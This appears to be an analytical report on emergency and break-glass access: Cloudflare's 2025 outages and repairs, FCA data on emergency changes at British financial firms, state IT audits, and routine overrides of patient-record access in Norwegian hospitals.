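*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first outage to a file that helps Cloudflare's servers recognise bots. Software rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network automatically. On 18 November, a change to database permissions made the software list entries more than once. The file outgrew a fixed limit in the program that handles web traffic, and the program crashed.

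The first errors reached customers' sites at 11:28 UTC. Only part of the database had the change at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to fail too. They sent out an earlier version of the file at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

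The outage of 5 December began with urgent security work. A critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had become public that week, and Cloudflare wanted to protect customers who used it. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its servers needed to hold more of each incoming request in memory, up to 1 MB instead of 128 KB, to inspect it for attacks. While rolling this change out gradually, engineers noticed that an internal test tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a system that applies changes to every server within seconds.

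They followed the written procedure and used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. This housekeeping change went out by the fast route, although the urgent change had gone out by the slow one. Nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the older version of the server software for years. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

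### The ordinary path was too fast

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to employees, then to free customers and then to a growing share of everyone else. The release system could automatically reverse a release if something looked wrong. Configuration changes, which alter the settings of running software, skipped these stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan, identifies the instant spread of configuration changes as the main thing the two outages had in common.

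Releasing a change in stages limits the damage even if the repair takes just as long. If the December change had gone to 1% of servers first and engineers had still needed 25 minutes to reverse it, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed instead of 28%. Automatic rollback can also shorten the failure, and it doesn't require an engineer to sign in.

Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, explains that Cloudflare has to get new firewall rules to its customers fast because attackers quickly exploit newly published flaws. The rule that caused the 2019 outage was a minor, non-urgent change in a test mode that blocks nothing, but the standard procedure still let engineers send it worldwide at once. It exhausted the servers' processing power, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. The company then promised to release firewall rules in stages and keep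 an instant route for active attacks, but six years later it still sent other kinds of configuration everywhere at once.

Engineers followed the procedure in both 2019 and December 2025. An after-the-fact review that checked only for compliance would have found nothing wrong with either change. A reviewer also has to ask why the procedure allows an instant worldwide change when nothing is urgent.

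The two outages had a common cause. Both changes spread instantly through the same route, which Cloudflare hadn't finished fixing after the first outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) cautions against reading much into two outages so close together, but its argument assumes independent events. If 12 plane crashes fell at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 0.005%, so clusters are normal.

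The fix was slow because it took a lot of work. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a system for staging every configuration change in a large network could take months to build and would then slow down each deployment. He thinks staging makes little sense for small companies, but he lists several costly failures at large ones that it might have contained. One was a 2023 outage that cost the monitoring company Datadog $5 million after its machines all updated their operating systems around the same time.

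### The emergency path was too slow

In both outages, according to Cloudflare, security controls kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal tools had stopped working along with the network. The company attributes part of the delay to circular dependencies. A circular dependency exists when the repair of a system requires something that itself needs the broken system. On 18 November, the circle ran roughly like this:

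1. The program that handles web traffic crashed.
2. Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare services use, receives its requests through that program, so it began to return errors.
3. Access, Cloudflare's sign-in service, relies on Workers KV, so most people who tried to sign in got an error page.
4. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with the same security products it sells, so engineers could lose the tools they needed to repair the program in step 1.

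People who had already signed in through Access stayed signed in, so an engineer's ability to help may have depended on having opened the right tool before 11:28.

Customers had a similar problem because Cloudflare's login page uses Turnstile, a check that the visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Customers without an open session couldn't log in, and only those with access tokens for their software could make changes another way. On the older version of Cloudflare's software, sites stayed up, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked real people. Some of these sites' owners could probably have fixed this by switching off the blocking rule if they had been able to log in.

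Engineers broke the circle at 13:05 by making Workers KV and Access fall back to an older version of the traffic program, which the bad file affected less. Customers could log in again by 13:10. But after the main repair, so many tried at once that the dashboard, where they manage their settings, was unreliable again from 14:40 to 15:30.

Cloudflare hasn't said how many minutes the access problems added to the outages. In November, the team wasn't confident that the bot file was the cause until 13:37, so diagnosis probably accounted for much of the delay, though missing tools may have slowed that too. In December, Cloudflare says engineers identified the problem "shortly after the change was applied", but they didn't reverse the change until 21 minutes after the automated alerts. Lack of access may explain a larger share of that delay.

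The 2019 outage provides a better measure. According to Graham-Cumming, at 14:02 someone proposed shutting down the firewall worldwide, and at 14:07 a team member managed to do it. In between, staff found that Access was down and had to use a bypass they had rarely practised. They later discovered that some colleagues had lost access because a security feature disabled the credentials of anyone who seldom used the control panel. Microsoft's advice that emergency credentials shouldn't expire is meant to prevent this kind of lockout.

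Facebook had the same trouble on a larger scale in October 2021. Facebook (2021) reports that a routine maintenance command disconnected its data centres after a bug prevented an audit tool from stopping the command. The failure made Facebook's servers impossible to find on the internet and broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to fix it. The backup network for reaching the equipment was also down. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where strict entry controls and hardware designed to be hard to modify slowed them further. Facebook still defends these security measures, arguing that they help every day and that such an outage should be rare.

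### What Cloudflare repaired

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the repair programme was complete. The programme's main addition to the ordinary path for changes is Snapstone, a system that bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the network for problems and restores the previous version automatically if it finds any. Cloudflare says that most internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, but does not say which ones still do. Those exceptions matter because an instant route for blocking attacks is a path for emergency changes, and changes made through it need review afterwards.

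Cloudflare also changed how its servers handle a bad bot file. A server that can't read a new file should now keep using the old one, or let traffic pass if it has no old one. If this had been in place on 18 November, the faulty file would probably have made bot detection worse without taking sites offline.

Cloudflare examined which tools engineers need to see, diagnose and change the live network in an emergency. It then built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Previously, only "a handful of people" could use break-glass access, and it opened a limited set of tools. The company made both the access and the tools more widely available.

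On 7 April 2026, after exercises in small teams, more than 200 staff took part in a drill of the new procedures. Like Microsoft's regular tests of emergency accounts, such a drill can reveal expired credentials. It can also reveal tools that depend on the failed system, but only if the organisers cut off the normal systems first. If normal sign-in still works during the drill, a backup route that relies on it will appear to work.

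A drill's usefulness depends on the scenario it simulates. Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. In 2021, once engineers had restored the connections, this practice helped them bring services back gradually, without a surge in traffic or electricity use that could have caused new crashes. But no drill had simulated the loss of the network that links the data centres, so the drills hadn't prepared staff for losing their normal and backup access together. Cloudflare doesn't say whether its April drill cut off normal sign-in, how many participants got through or how long they took.

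### The price of wider access

Google's engineers recommend restricting break-glass access to very few people, but Cloudflare has moved toward giving it to more. Its old arrangement was weak because the few people with access could be asleep or travelling, and they couldn't know every service well enough to repair it. If each of the 18 services has a dozen engineers sharing on-call duty, 216 people might need access.

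An attacker could also steal the credentials of anyone with emergency access. Czapiński and Wolafka's formula for mistakes also applies to thefts. If each person had a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an emergency credential, the chance of at least one theft would be about 0.5% for five people and about 18% for 200, roughly the number of people in the drill. Cloudflare hasn't said how many people now have access. The risk of theft exists all year, whereas the company's worst outage before November 2025 was in 2019.

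Facebook's argument for accepting a slower recovery applies to Cloudflare too, though with less force. A Facebook outage mostly interrupts Facebook's own services, while a Cloudflare outage interrupts other companies' businesses, and many of them can't do anything about it until Cloudflare recovers. But a stolen Cloudflare credential could also harm those companies, because the network inspects their traffic for attacks. The case for giving more people emergency access is strongest if each person's access is narrow. An engineer who runs the login check could have a backup route to that check alone, closed until normal sign-in fails or someone declares an incident. Two hundred such routes may be safer than five that open everything. Cloudflare hasn't said whether it limits access in this way.

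Wider access also gives reviewers more work, because someone has to match each use of it to an incident or a drill. Otherwise, an intruder could easily go unnoticed during a drill with 200 participants. The log must also keep working during an outage. If it is behind the same failed network as the repair tools, the actions that most need review may not be recorded.

Cloudflare has published no figures on how often staff use the new paths, how many uses are necessary or how often anyone reviews them. Its short definition of break-glass procedures in the 2025 plan covers who may gain extra privileges and why, but doesn't mention a later review. The company may well have one, since it keeps fine-grained controls on its other tools. Outsiders can't tell whether making emergency access easier to get also made misuse easier.

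### Whether later incidents tested the repairs

Cloudflare's repair programme caused its next major outage, on 20 February 2026, before the April drill. Engineers were automating a risky manual task, the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new software was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion. Because its request left out a value, it received a list of all the blocks and started deleting them.

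The program worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Restoring them took until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give a total duration of 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the times in their log span only a little over five hours. The system meant to allow fast rollback wasn't live yet. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers this kind of gap unavoidable because a known risk remains until the repair is ready.

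This time, customers could log in, and some could restore their own addresses through the dashboard, but others, including the hosting service Laravel Cloud, could not. Laravel (2026) reports that the option was unavailable and that Cloudflare had to unlock the addresses, which left the service disrupted for about 3 hours and 15 minutes. Tuber and Trumic don't report that Cloudflare's own staff had trouble reaching their tools. Some of the restoration was difficult, and Hochstein wonders whether engineers had tools ready for it or had to improvise. If they improvised, the backup sign-in routes alone would not have made the work much faster.

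As of late October 2026, Cloudflare's list of outage posts included none about an outage of its own after February. It included five between June and December 2025, so the gap is some evidence that the company now breaks its network less often, though Cloudflare chooses which incidents to write about. The gap provides no evidence about the emergency paths, which engineers need only when the network fails. outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) reports a partial outage of the dashboard and related services in the European Union on 20 November 2026. Cloudflare's security features and delivery of stored files kept working, and the notice doesn't mention emergency access.

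## Emergency changes in financial firms and public bodies

Banks, insurers and government departments answer to regulators and auditors, who sometimes publish how often these organisations make emergency changes. The largest count of emergency changes comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which collected British financial firms' records of the changes they made in 2019. State auditors in Illinois have also checked whether anyone reviewed emergency changes afterwards.

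### From declaration to review

The details differ between organisations, but an emergency change usually goes through these steps:

1. The person running the response to an incident declares that a repair can't wait for the normal process, and links it to the incident's number.
2. A few people approve it by phone or chat. Many organisations have an emergency change advisory board for this, made up of two or three people who know the affected service and answer at any hour. Others let one manager decide.
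3. Engineers test only the essentials, which are whether the repair works and whether they can undo it.
4. They make the change and watch the service to see if it recovers.
5. Once the service is stable, someone completes the record with the details of the repair, its timing and the approver's name.
6. A reviewer examines the change and requests any follow-up work.

Emergency changes get so little testing that the plan for undoing them becomes the main protection. Firms at the FCA's workshops stressed that well-tested rollback plans can spare customers the effects of a failed change. These plans often cover what to tell customers and which other channels they can use in the meantime.

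The Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology, which hosts computer systems for other state agencies, uses a short version of the procedure. The Illinois Auditor General's *Information Technology Hosting Services* describes the rules for the year to June 2021. Before an ordinary change with a significant impact, staff had to submit plans for testing, making and backing out the change, and get approval. In an emergency, they needed only a supervisor's verbal approval to start work. They completed the record after the emergency, and it had to include a "post-implementation review", the department's term for after-the-fact review.

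Verbal approval is fast, but it leaves no record until somebody writes it down, and that person may be the engineer who made the change. If she misremembers what the supervisor agreed to, a reviewer has little to check her account against. A chat message would take a few seconds longer and would record who gave the approval and when.

### How many changes are emergencies

The FCA asked eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers for 18 measures of how they handled changes. Four more firms supplied their complete logs of changes and incidents. Together, the firms made over a million changes to production in 2019.

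| Type of change | Number | Share that caused an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% | 2,600 |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% | About 500 |

The last figure is calculated from 1.5% of 33,000, which is 495. It is approximate because the FCA gives 1.5% as an average and doesn't say whether large firms have more weight in it. The totals also don't match exactly. If 13,767 incidents are 1.6% of all changes, there were about 860,000 changes, not over a million. The FCA may have left the four firms with complete logs out of some figures.

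Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. The average firm made 35,000 changes in the year. At that volume, a 4% rate would mean 1,400 emergency changes, or about four a day, and a 20% rate would mean 7,000, or about 19 a day.

Old technology may explain some of this variation. Over 90% of the firms relied to some extent on what the FCA calls legacy technology, meaning outdated systems that are still in use although upgrades are available. Firms with more of it tended to make more emergency changes, and a higher proportion of those changes caused incidents. This is a correlation, and firms with more old technology may also differ in other ways. But a causal link is plausible, because engineers have patched many of these systems for years, which makes it hard to predict how changing one part will affect the rest. If old systems are the cause, telling staff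 to declare fewer emergencies won't help much.

### Why emergency changes didn't fail more often

Emergency changes caused incidents about as often as changes in general, even though shortened checks should let more mistakes through. At the general rate of 1.6%, the 33,000 emergency changes would have caused 528 incidents instead of 495, a difference that rounding alone could produce.

One explanation the FCA offers is that an incident was often already open. If some of a bank's customers can't pay by card and an emergency change spreads the fault to everyone, engineers may record this under the existing incident number, so no new incident appears in the statistics. If this happened with one emergency change in 100, the share that did harm would be 2.5% rather than 1.5%. A researcher with complete logs could look for such cases by checking how often an incident got worse after an emergency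 change or needed a second emergency change.

The FCA also suggests that staff may be more aware of the risks when they make emergency changes. Several experts may already be on the call, watching the same graphs. But they may be tired and under pressure, and the FCA has no measure of how careful they were.

Emergency changes may also be smaller than most. Restoring one setting, for example, alters much less than replacing a payment system. Two of the FCA's other findings fit this explanation. Firms that released smaller changes more frequently had fewer problems, and workshop participants blamed the failure rate of major changes on their complexity and on how hard they were to divide up. However, the FCA published nothing on the size of emergency changes.

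The 1.5% figure also counts a brief glitch the same as a day-long outage. Changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as highly severe in 2019, compared with 7.4% of those that customers could notice. Failed changes can evidently be serious, but the FCA doesn't break the severe incidents down by type of change, so the roughly 500 incidents that followed emergency changes may have been mostly trivial or may have included some of the year's worst.

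### What the figures can tell us about prior approval

Overall failure rates don't show whether full approval prevents incidents, because the changes themselves differ. Changes that skipped part of the approval process failed no more often than others, while major changes, which generally receive more scrutiny, fail more than twice as often. Neither result shows that approval is useless or scrutiny harmful. A fair test would compare similar repairs with and without full approval. If small repairs failed 1% of the time with full approval and 1.5% without it, the shortened process would have caused about 165 extra incidents among 33,000 changes. The FCA's data can't confirm or rule this out.

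Emergency changes normally receive some approval, so 1.5% isn't the failure rate of unapproved changes. Approval is also meant to stop dishonest changes, which might never appear in a count of incidents. For example, an employee who alters a program to divert small payments to himself has good reason to keep the service running.

The figures on change advisory boards are less favourable to the traditional process. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in the whole of 2019. The FCA suggests that many boards may work more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, mostly scheduling changes so that they don't collide. Similarly, the Las Vegas City Auditor's Office reports that the committee that controls changes to the city's systems rejected two of the 540 requests it considered in 2019.

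A high approval rate is weak evidence of a bad board, though. Engineers may improve or withdraw poor proposals before the meeting because they expect hard questions. Since only 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, a board with perfect foresight would still have approved the great majority. The 2,600 incidents are more worrying than the approval rate because they happened despite the extra scrutiny.

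Participants in the FCA's workshops wanted subject experts to review emergency changes as well as major ones, which seems sensible. DORA's research had already found no evidence that heavy external approval reduced failures, so an organisation may lose little by skipping a board meeting. It probably loses more by skipping a review by a colleague who understands the system, and that review may take only a two-minute phone call.

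### Whether the later review takes place

The FCA doesn't report how often firms reviewed their emergency changes afterwards. The Illinois Auditor General tested a sample of 16 emergency changes and found that three (19%) had no review and six (38%) had no review completed within two business days. It isn't clear whether the six include the three, so between seven and ten of the 16 had a review on time.

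The sample is too small to support a precise rate. Even if the auditors chose the changes at random, three out of 16 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 46%. They also tested only whether a review existed and when someone completed it, so a reviewer who wrote "no issues" without looking at anything would have passed.

Paperwork was missing from the department's ordinary changes too. Of 60 low-impact changes, 16 lacked approval from the manager in charge of the change process. Of 60 changes with a significant or extensive impact, six had no back-out plan. Time pressure therefore can't fully explain the missing reviews. Two of the department's guides also contradicted each other about which approvals staff needed, which probably added to the problem.

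According to the Illinois Auditor General's *Department of Innovation and Technology* (2021), officials accepted the recommendation to make the controls work. In an audit of the same services for fiscal year 2025, the Auditor General made a recommendation that focused on the control environment and access and didn't single out changes. That may be a sign of improvement, but it doesn't establish that every emergency change now gets a review. Routine access reviews still had gaps. In one of the three monthly reviews the auditors tested, nobody had verified who could enter the secured area of the state's computing centre.

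Reviewers also need a complete list of the items to review. In 2021, the Illinois Auditor General asked the department for a list of all modifications to employees' and contractors' access. The department couldn't produce one, so the auditors couldn't test any of those modifications. An organisation with the same gap in its records of emergency access couldn't show that it had reviewed every use.

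The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026) reports a related weakness in how the state changes its accounting software, though it covers program changes in general rather than emergencies in particular. Managers of one system, which helps staff prepare the state's annual financial report, believed that users would detect any unauthorised change when they reviewed the system after an update. The auditors considered this a mistake. Users can tell whether a report comes out right, but they are unlikely to notice extra code that does something else as well. The only developer with the technical knowledge to review the code had also written it.

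The main accounting system had more staff, but a change's developer and assigned reviewer could agree between themselves to skip the detailed code review. The auditors examined six records of changes that were subject to the review requirement and found no evidence of a detailed review in any of them. An organisation that lets the author of an emergency change help decide whether to review it will have the same problem.

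The Florida Auditor General recommended reconciliation for the smaller system, which means comparing the changes that reached production with the tickets that authorised them. Google's daily search for programs that break its current policy serves a similar purpose. Without reconciliation, reviewers never learn of a change that nobody recorded. The Florida auditors refer to nine program changes in the smaller system during the year and, elsewhere, to seven change tickets. One ticket may cover several changes, or one of the numbers may be a mistake, but reconciliation would explain the difference.

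In 2018, the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor found that the recorded changes it tested at the state's central IT agency followed the agency's standards. But the agency lacked key controls for detecting unauthorised changes, so this finding gives little assurance about changes that staff made outside the official process.

These audits can't show how often reviews are missing in general. Auditors look for weak spots, and they often test a handful of records from one organisation. The Florida Auditor General states that, unless otherwise indicated, it didn't select items to project the results statistically. The 19% figure from Illinois covers 16 changes at one department in one year, and a bank with a dedicated review team might do much better.

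### How ordinary work becomes an emergency

There seems to be no newer public count on the scale of the FCA's, so it is hard to know whether emergency changes have become more common since 2019. The FCA's pilot study, which covered four firms in 2018, is too small to establish a trend. Its average emergency rate was 7.5%, well above the 3–5% in the main study, but one unusual firm could account for the difference. For example, three firms at about 3.3% and one at 20% would average 7.5%.

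All these figures also depend on how firms label their changes. The FCA's examples of an emergency change are a repair for a major incident and a security patch. But someone at the firm decides which changes can't wait, and that person may have a reason to label too many as emergencies.

Engineers often request emergency changes because of the release calendar. Most firms in the study changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. An engineer who misses a quarterly release by a day must wait about three months for the next one, unless she can persuade someone that her change is an emergency. A team that is late with work for a legal deadline has the same incentive.

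Staff can sometimes relabel a routine change as an emergency without making a false statement. For example, the owner of a security certificate may know a year ahead that it expires on 1 June but do nothing until 31 May, when replacing it really is urgent. An engineer making a genuine emergency repair may also add two unrelated improvements because the approver is already on the phone. The record would show one emergency change with a valid incident number. Staff can also get used to the faster route, as hospital workers in Norway did with exceptional access to patient records.

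Relabelling ordinary changes as emergencies makes it harder to find the staff time for proper review. Reviewing 7,000 emergency changes a year, at half an hour each, would take about two people working full time.

Sending ordinary changes through the emergency route can also make emergency changes look safer than they are. For example, a firm might make 1,000 real emergency changes, of which 3% cause incidents, and send 1,000 ordinary changes through the same route, of which 1% do. Its emergency failure rate would fall from 3% to 2%, although the real emergencies would be as risky as before. This could be another reason why the FCA's 1.5% is so low. It is unlikely to explain the differences between firms, though, because those with more old technology tended to have both more emergency changes and more failures among them.

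A firm with an emergency-change rate near 20% deserves a closer look, but the cause may be fragile systems rather than poor discipline. A very low rate doesn't prove good discipline, because if managers set a target for reducing emergency changes, staff can meet it by recording real emergencies under another category or not at all.

A reviewer can catch much of the misuse of the emergency route by comparing dates. If an engineer finished writing a repair five days before the outage began, the outage wasn't the reason for it. A cluster of emergency changes just after each scheduled release suggests that teams are missing the deadline and using the emergency route to catch up. A security patch may have no incident to compare it with, so the reviewer can ask when the firm learned of the flaw and what happened between then and the patch.

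If the dates suggest that the release schedule is driving emergency changes, more frequent releases are a better remedy than stricter emergency rules. An engineer who misses a weekly release waits only seven days for the next one, so she has less reason to call her change urgent. The FCA found that smaller, more frequent releases caused fewer problems, which suggests that firms can release more often without giving up safety. However, the firms that did so also tended to have more automation and less old technology.

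## A Norwegian hospital where exceptional access became routine

Hospital staff also use access meant for exceptions in their ordinary work, though to open patients' records rather than to change a live system. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system whose users could override its access limits. They concluded that staff overrode the limits too often and too widely for the overrides to count as exceptions.

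### Why hospitals allow overrides

Hospital record systems allow access when in doubt, as Hystad (2014) points out in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records. Most safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling, refuse it. In a hospital, wrongly refusing access can be worse than wrongly allowing it. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that blocking legitimate access can worsen a patient's condition or even lead to death.

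Better rules can prevent only some of these refusals. Record systems usually grant access by role and department, so a nurse on the heart ward can open the records of that ward's patients. But a patient who arrives with chest pain may turn out to have a lung problem, move to another ward and return a week later. Each move brings in staff whose need for access the rules don't cover. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that clinicians therefore need a way to bypass the limits in emergencies and other unexpected situations.

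American law makes a similar allowance. The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have a procedure for obtaining the information they need during an emergency, but lets them choose the method.

### 54,096 overrides in one month

Hystad summarises the counts in Røstad's thesis, which appear to come from the same research as the 2006 paper. They cover one month at eight hospitals in central Norway that used DocuLive, a record system made by Siemens. It offered two kinds of override:

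- **Self-granted access** covers legitimate work that the normal permissions don't allow for. The employee gives a reason and opens the record.
- **Emergency access** is for real emergencies. Norwegian record systems usually add hurdles, such as retyping a password, and the health sector's code of conduct tells hospitals to follow up every use as a deviation from normal practice.

Only emergency access is break-glass access in the strict sense, and staff used it 67 times during the month. They used self-granted access 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record views. Counting both as emergency access would overstate the number of emergencies by a factor of about 800.

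Hystad's figure of 0.07% for emergency access doesn't fit the same total. If the 54,096 overrides were 17% of all views, there were about 318,000 views, and the 67 emergency accesses were only 0.02% of them. The 0.07% would fit a total of about 96,000, so it may be a share of patients' records, not views. That would mean more than one override for every two records. The share of records affected was probably lower, because staff may have overridden the limits on the same record several times.

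Many of the reasons in the log were useless to a reviewer. Røstad and Edsberg found that staff had picked them from a preset list or typed something uninformative. The informative ones pointed to gaps in the permissions, and Røstad went on to recommend six new entries for the list:

- referrals from doctors
- requests for information from other hospitals or health workers
- questions from patients or their relatives
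- requests from insurers, lawyers or people handling complaints
- visits to outpatient clinics
- patients whom nobody had registered correctly, so that the system refused access although they were physically on the ward

Hospitals deal with such things every day. The override hid the last one, a clerical error, because staff could open the record without anyone correcting the registration.

### Later counts from Norway

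The most recent count in Hystad's thesis is his own, from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway. The hospital's record system had 6,576 users, who overrode its access limits 33,577 times in August and September 2013, or about 550 times a day.

| Reason recorded | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Request from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
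| Finishing earlier work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Request from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

At Sørlandet, secretaries averaged 19.9 overrides each over the two months, and senior doctors averaged 7.6. Multiplying each job's average by its number of staff gives about 11,700 overrides by secretaries, a third of the total, and about 5,400 by senior doctors and doctors in specialist training combined.

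An earlier project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found in 2008 that staff used self-granted access for about 15% of the documents they opened. Røstad's figure of 17% is close, but it is a share of record views rather than documents.

The number of overrides also depends on how long each one lasts. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, describes tests at four hospital trusts in 2014. Self-granted access lasted one hour in Oslo and 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. An employee who returned to the same record throughout the day might have to override the limits several times in Oslo but only once at the northern hospital. The northern hospital would therefore count fewer overrides but protect records less, especially as a single override there also opened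 the record to other staff for the whole 24 hours.

All these figures are more than ten years old and come from one country. They show that overrides can become routine in a well-funded health system, but not how common overrides are in hospitals today.

### How an exception becomes a habit

At two of the trusts that Riksrevisjonen tested, normal access to a patient's record ended 30 days after discharge. A hospital secretary who had to send a late test result to the patient's family doctor five weeks after discharge would be unable to open the record through normal access. When Hystad asked a panel of users to name the main problems with access control, they said they had to override the limits too often, including for test results, letters to family doctors and closed cases.

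The secretary has to give a reason on the override screen before she can open the record. The panel's second-ranked complaint was that the list lacked suitable reasons, so she may have to choose the closest one. In the 2014 tests, the system at all four trusts also accepted any word or character as a reason, so she could open the record by typing a full stop.

When nobody asks a user about an override afterwards and the patient gets the right treatment, the user will probably think less about which reason to choose next time. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the people who overrode the access limits most often made no deliberate choice of reason. In interviews with 17 frequent users there, about half called the procedure irritating, and the other half said that you get used to it.

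Users also complained about the number of keystrokes. A few extra clicks mostly annoy people and do little to deter them from overriding the limits when the alternative is to leave work undone. Removing the clicks would save time and make overriding even easier.

The overrides also produce more log entries than anyone has time to check. At two minutes each, Sørlandet's overrides would take about 560 hours a month to review, the full working time of three or four people. Reviewing its 90 or so monthly uses of emergency access would take three hours. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes systems that alert a responsible person to each override so that somebody can investigate it. At Sørlandet, that person would get 550 alerts a day and would soon stop reading them.

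Hospitals rarely checked their access logs. Riksrevisjonen found that the University Hospital of North Norway had carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did about ten a year. Only one of the tested departments checked its own staff's access without being asked. The trust in Bergen, however, reviewed its emergency access log every month. It could do this because it kept emergency access separate from the much larger number of everyday overrides.

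If nobody reads the log, the original fault can also persist, because the hospital doesn't discover that secretaries keep needing records after the 30 days are up. Røstad and Edsberg suggest that analysing a more structured and detailed log could show hospitals how to reduce the need for overrides.

### Attempts to reduce the number of overrides

Norway's main remedy has been to tie access to decisions about treatment. For example, when a doctor refers a patient to another department, the referral gives the people who will handle it access to the record. In a master's thesis, Magnussen and Stavik simulated this approach and compared it with access by role. They expected the approach to reduce overrides and save staff considerable time.

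Sørlandet adopted the new approach in October 2012. Hystad's count of 33,577 overrides comes from the following year, so the change didn't make them rare. It may still have reduced them, but he gives no earlier figure for comparison. No published measurement seems to show that either better-fitting permissions or on-screen warnings led to fewer overrides in a Norwegian hospital.

A fall in overrides wouldn't necessarily be good news, because a hospital can eliminate them by letting all staff read every record, which leaves patients with less privacy than before. Sørlandet gave staff wider normal access than it had first intended, partly because they found the overrides cumbersome.

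Warnings may deter staff from reading records they need. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of 395 health workers said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. In another survey, of 264 staff in Oslo, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them in this way. A hospital that introduces a stern warning should therefore check whether clinicians are failing to read information they need, as well as whether overrides have fallen.

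### Abuse or badly designed permissions

The Norwegian counts fit bad design better than widespread snooping. Staff gave reasons that describe ordinary work, and those who most often overrode the limits had jobs handling records for many departments. Hystad also cites the survey of 395 health workers on this point, because 26.5% said missing access had kept them from doing tasks.

But staff choose the reasons themselves. Quality assurance accounted for 30% of the overrides at Sørlandet, and the log can't show how many of those 10,031 entries came from people checking quality and how many from people picking a familiar option. In the same survey, 17.6% of respondents admitted to having read a record at least once without a professional reason. That is a share of respondents, not of record views, so almost every override could still be honest. The people who admitted this may not have needed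 an override either, because normal access is often broad enough to let a curious nurse read about a neighbour on her own ward.

A hospital could learn more from a random sample of overrides. If an employee opened a patient record to send documents to an insurer, the hospital should have the insurer's request and a copy of the reply. If 97 out of 100 overrides have supporting paperwork like this, the permissions are probably at fault. If only 60 do, either the paperwork is poor or employees opened many patient records without explanation, and the hospital needs to look more closely.

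Comparing people who do the same job would also help. If all the secretaries in a department override the limits about 20 times in two months, their work probably requires it, but one who does so 200 times may have unusual duties or be reading records improperly. Hystad's averages can't distinguish these cases, because a few very heavy users could produce the same average as a department of moderate ones. Hospitals also have statistical methods for spotting improper access in their logs.

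The most direct test is to change a permission and see whether overrides fall. Suppose a hospital extends secretaries' normal access from 30 days after discharge to 60, and their overrides fall by 80%. Most of the overrides were then probably for late paperwork, and a reviewer has only the remaining 20% to check. The test is imperfect because any snooping within the extra 30 days would no longer appear as an override.

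### How far this applies to computer operations

Much of this could happen in any organisation that lets people override a limit. An engineer whose permissions don't fit her job will learn to use the override the way the secretary did. Microsoft's system for temporary roles accepts an invented ticket number, much as the Norwegian record systems accepted a full stop. Some British financial firms label almost 20% of their changes as emergencies.

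A hospital override usually lets an employee see one patient's record, whereas an engineer with emergency access to production may be able to disable a service for everyone. If one override in 10,000 led to a serious mistake or misuse, 550 overrides a day would produce one about every 18 days. In a hospital, that might mean someone had read a patient's psychiatric notes without good reason, which is serious for that patient, but in a bank it might mean nobody could pay by card. An operations team therefore has reason to worry at a much lower rate of use than Sørlandet's.

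Mistakes in operations are easier to notice, though. A bad change often sets off an alarm within minutes, and engineers can often reverse it. When hospital staff read a patient record they don't need, no alarm goes off, and nobody can make them forget what they read. A company has the same problem when an engineer uses emergency access only to look at customers' data.

Operations teams also have a better way to reduce overrides, which is to replace broad access with narrow tools, as Google does. A hospital that wants fewer overrides usually has to let more people read more records. Hospitals could partly do the same as Google, though. Hystad's panel wanted to be able to choose which part of a record an override opens, so that someone answering a question about a patient's medicines, for example, could open only the medication list.

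## How misuse is found in hospital access logs

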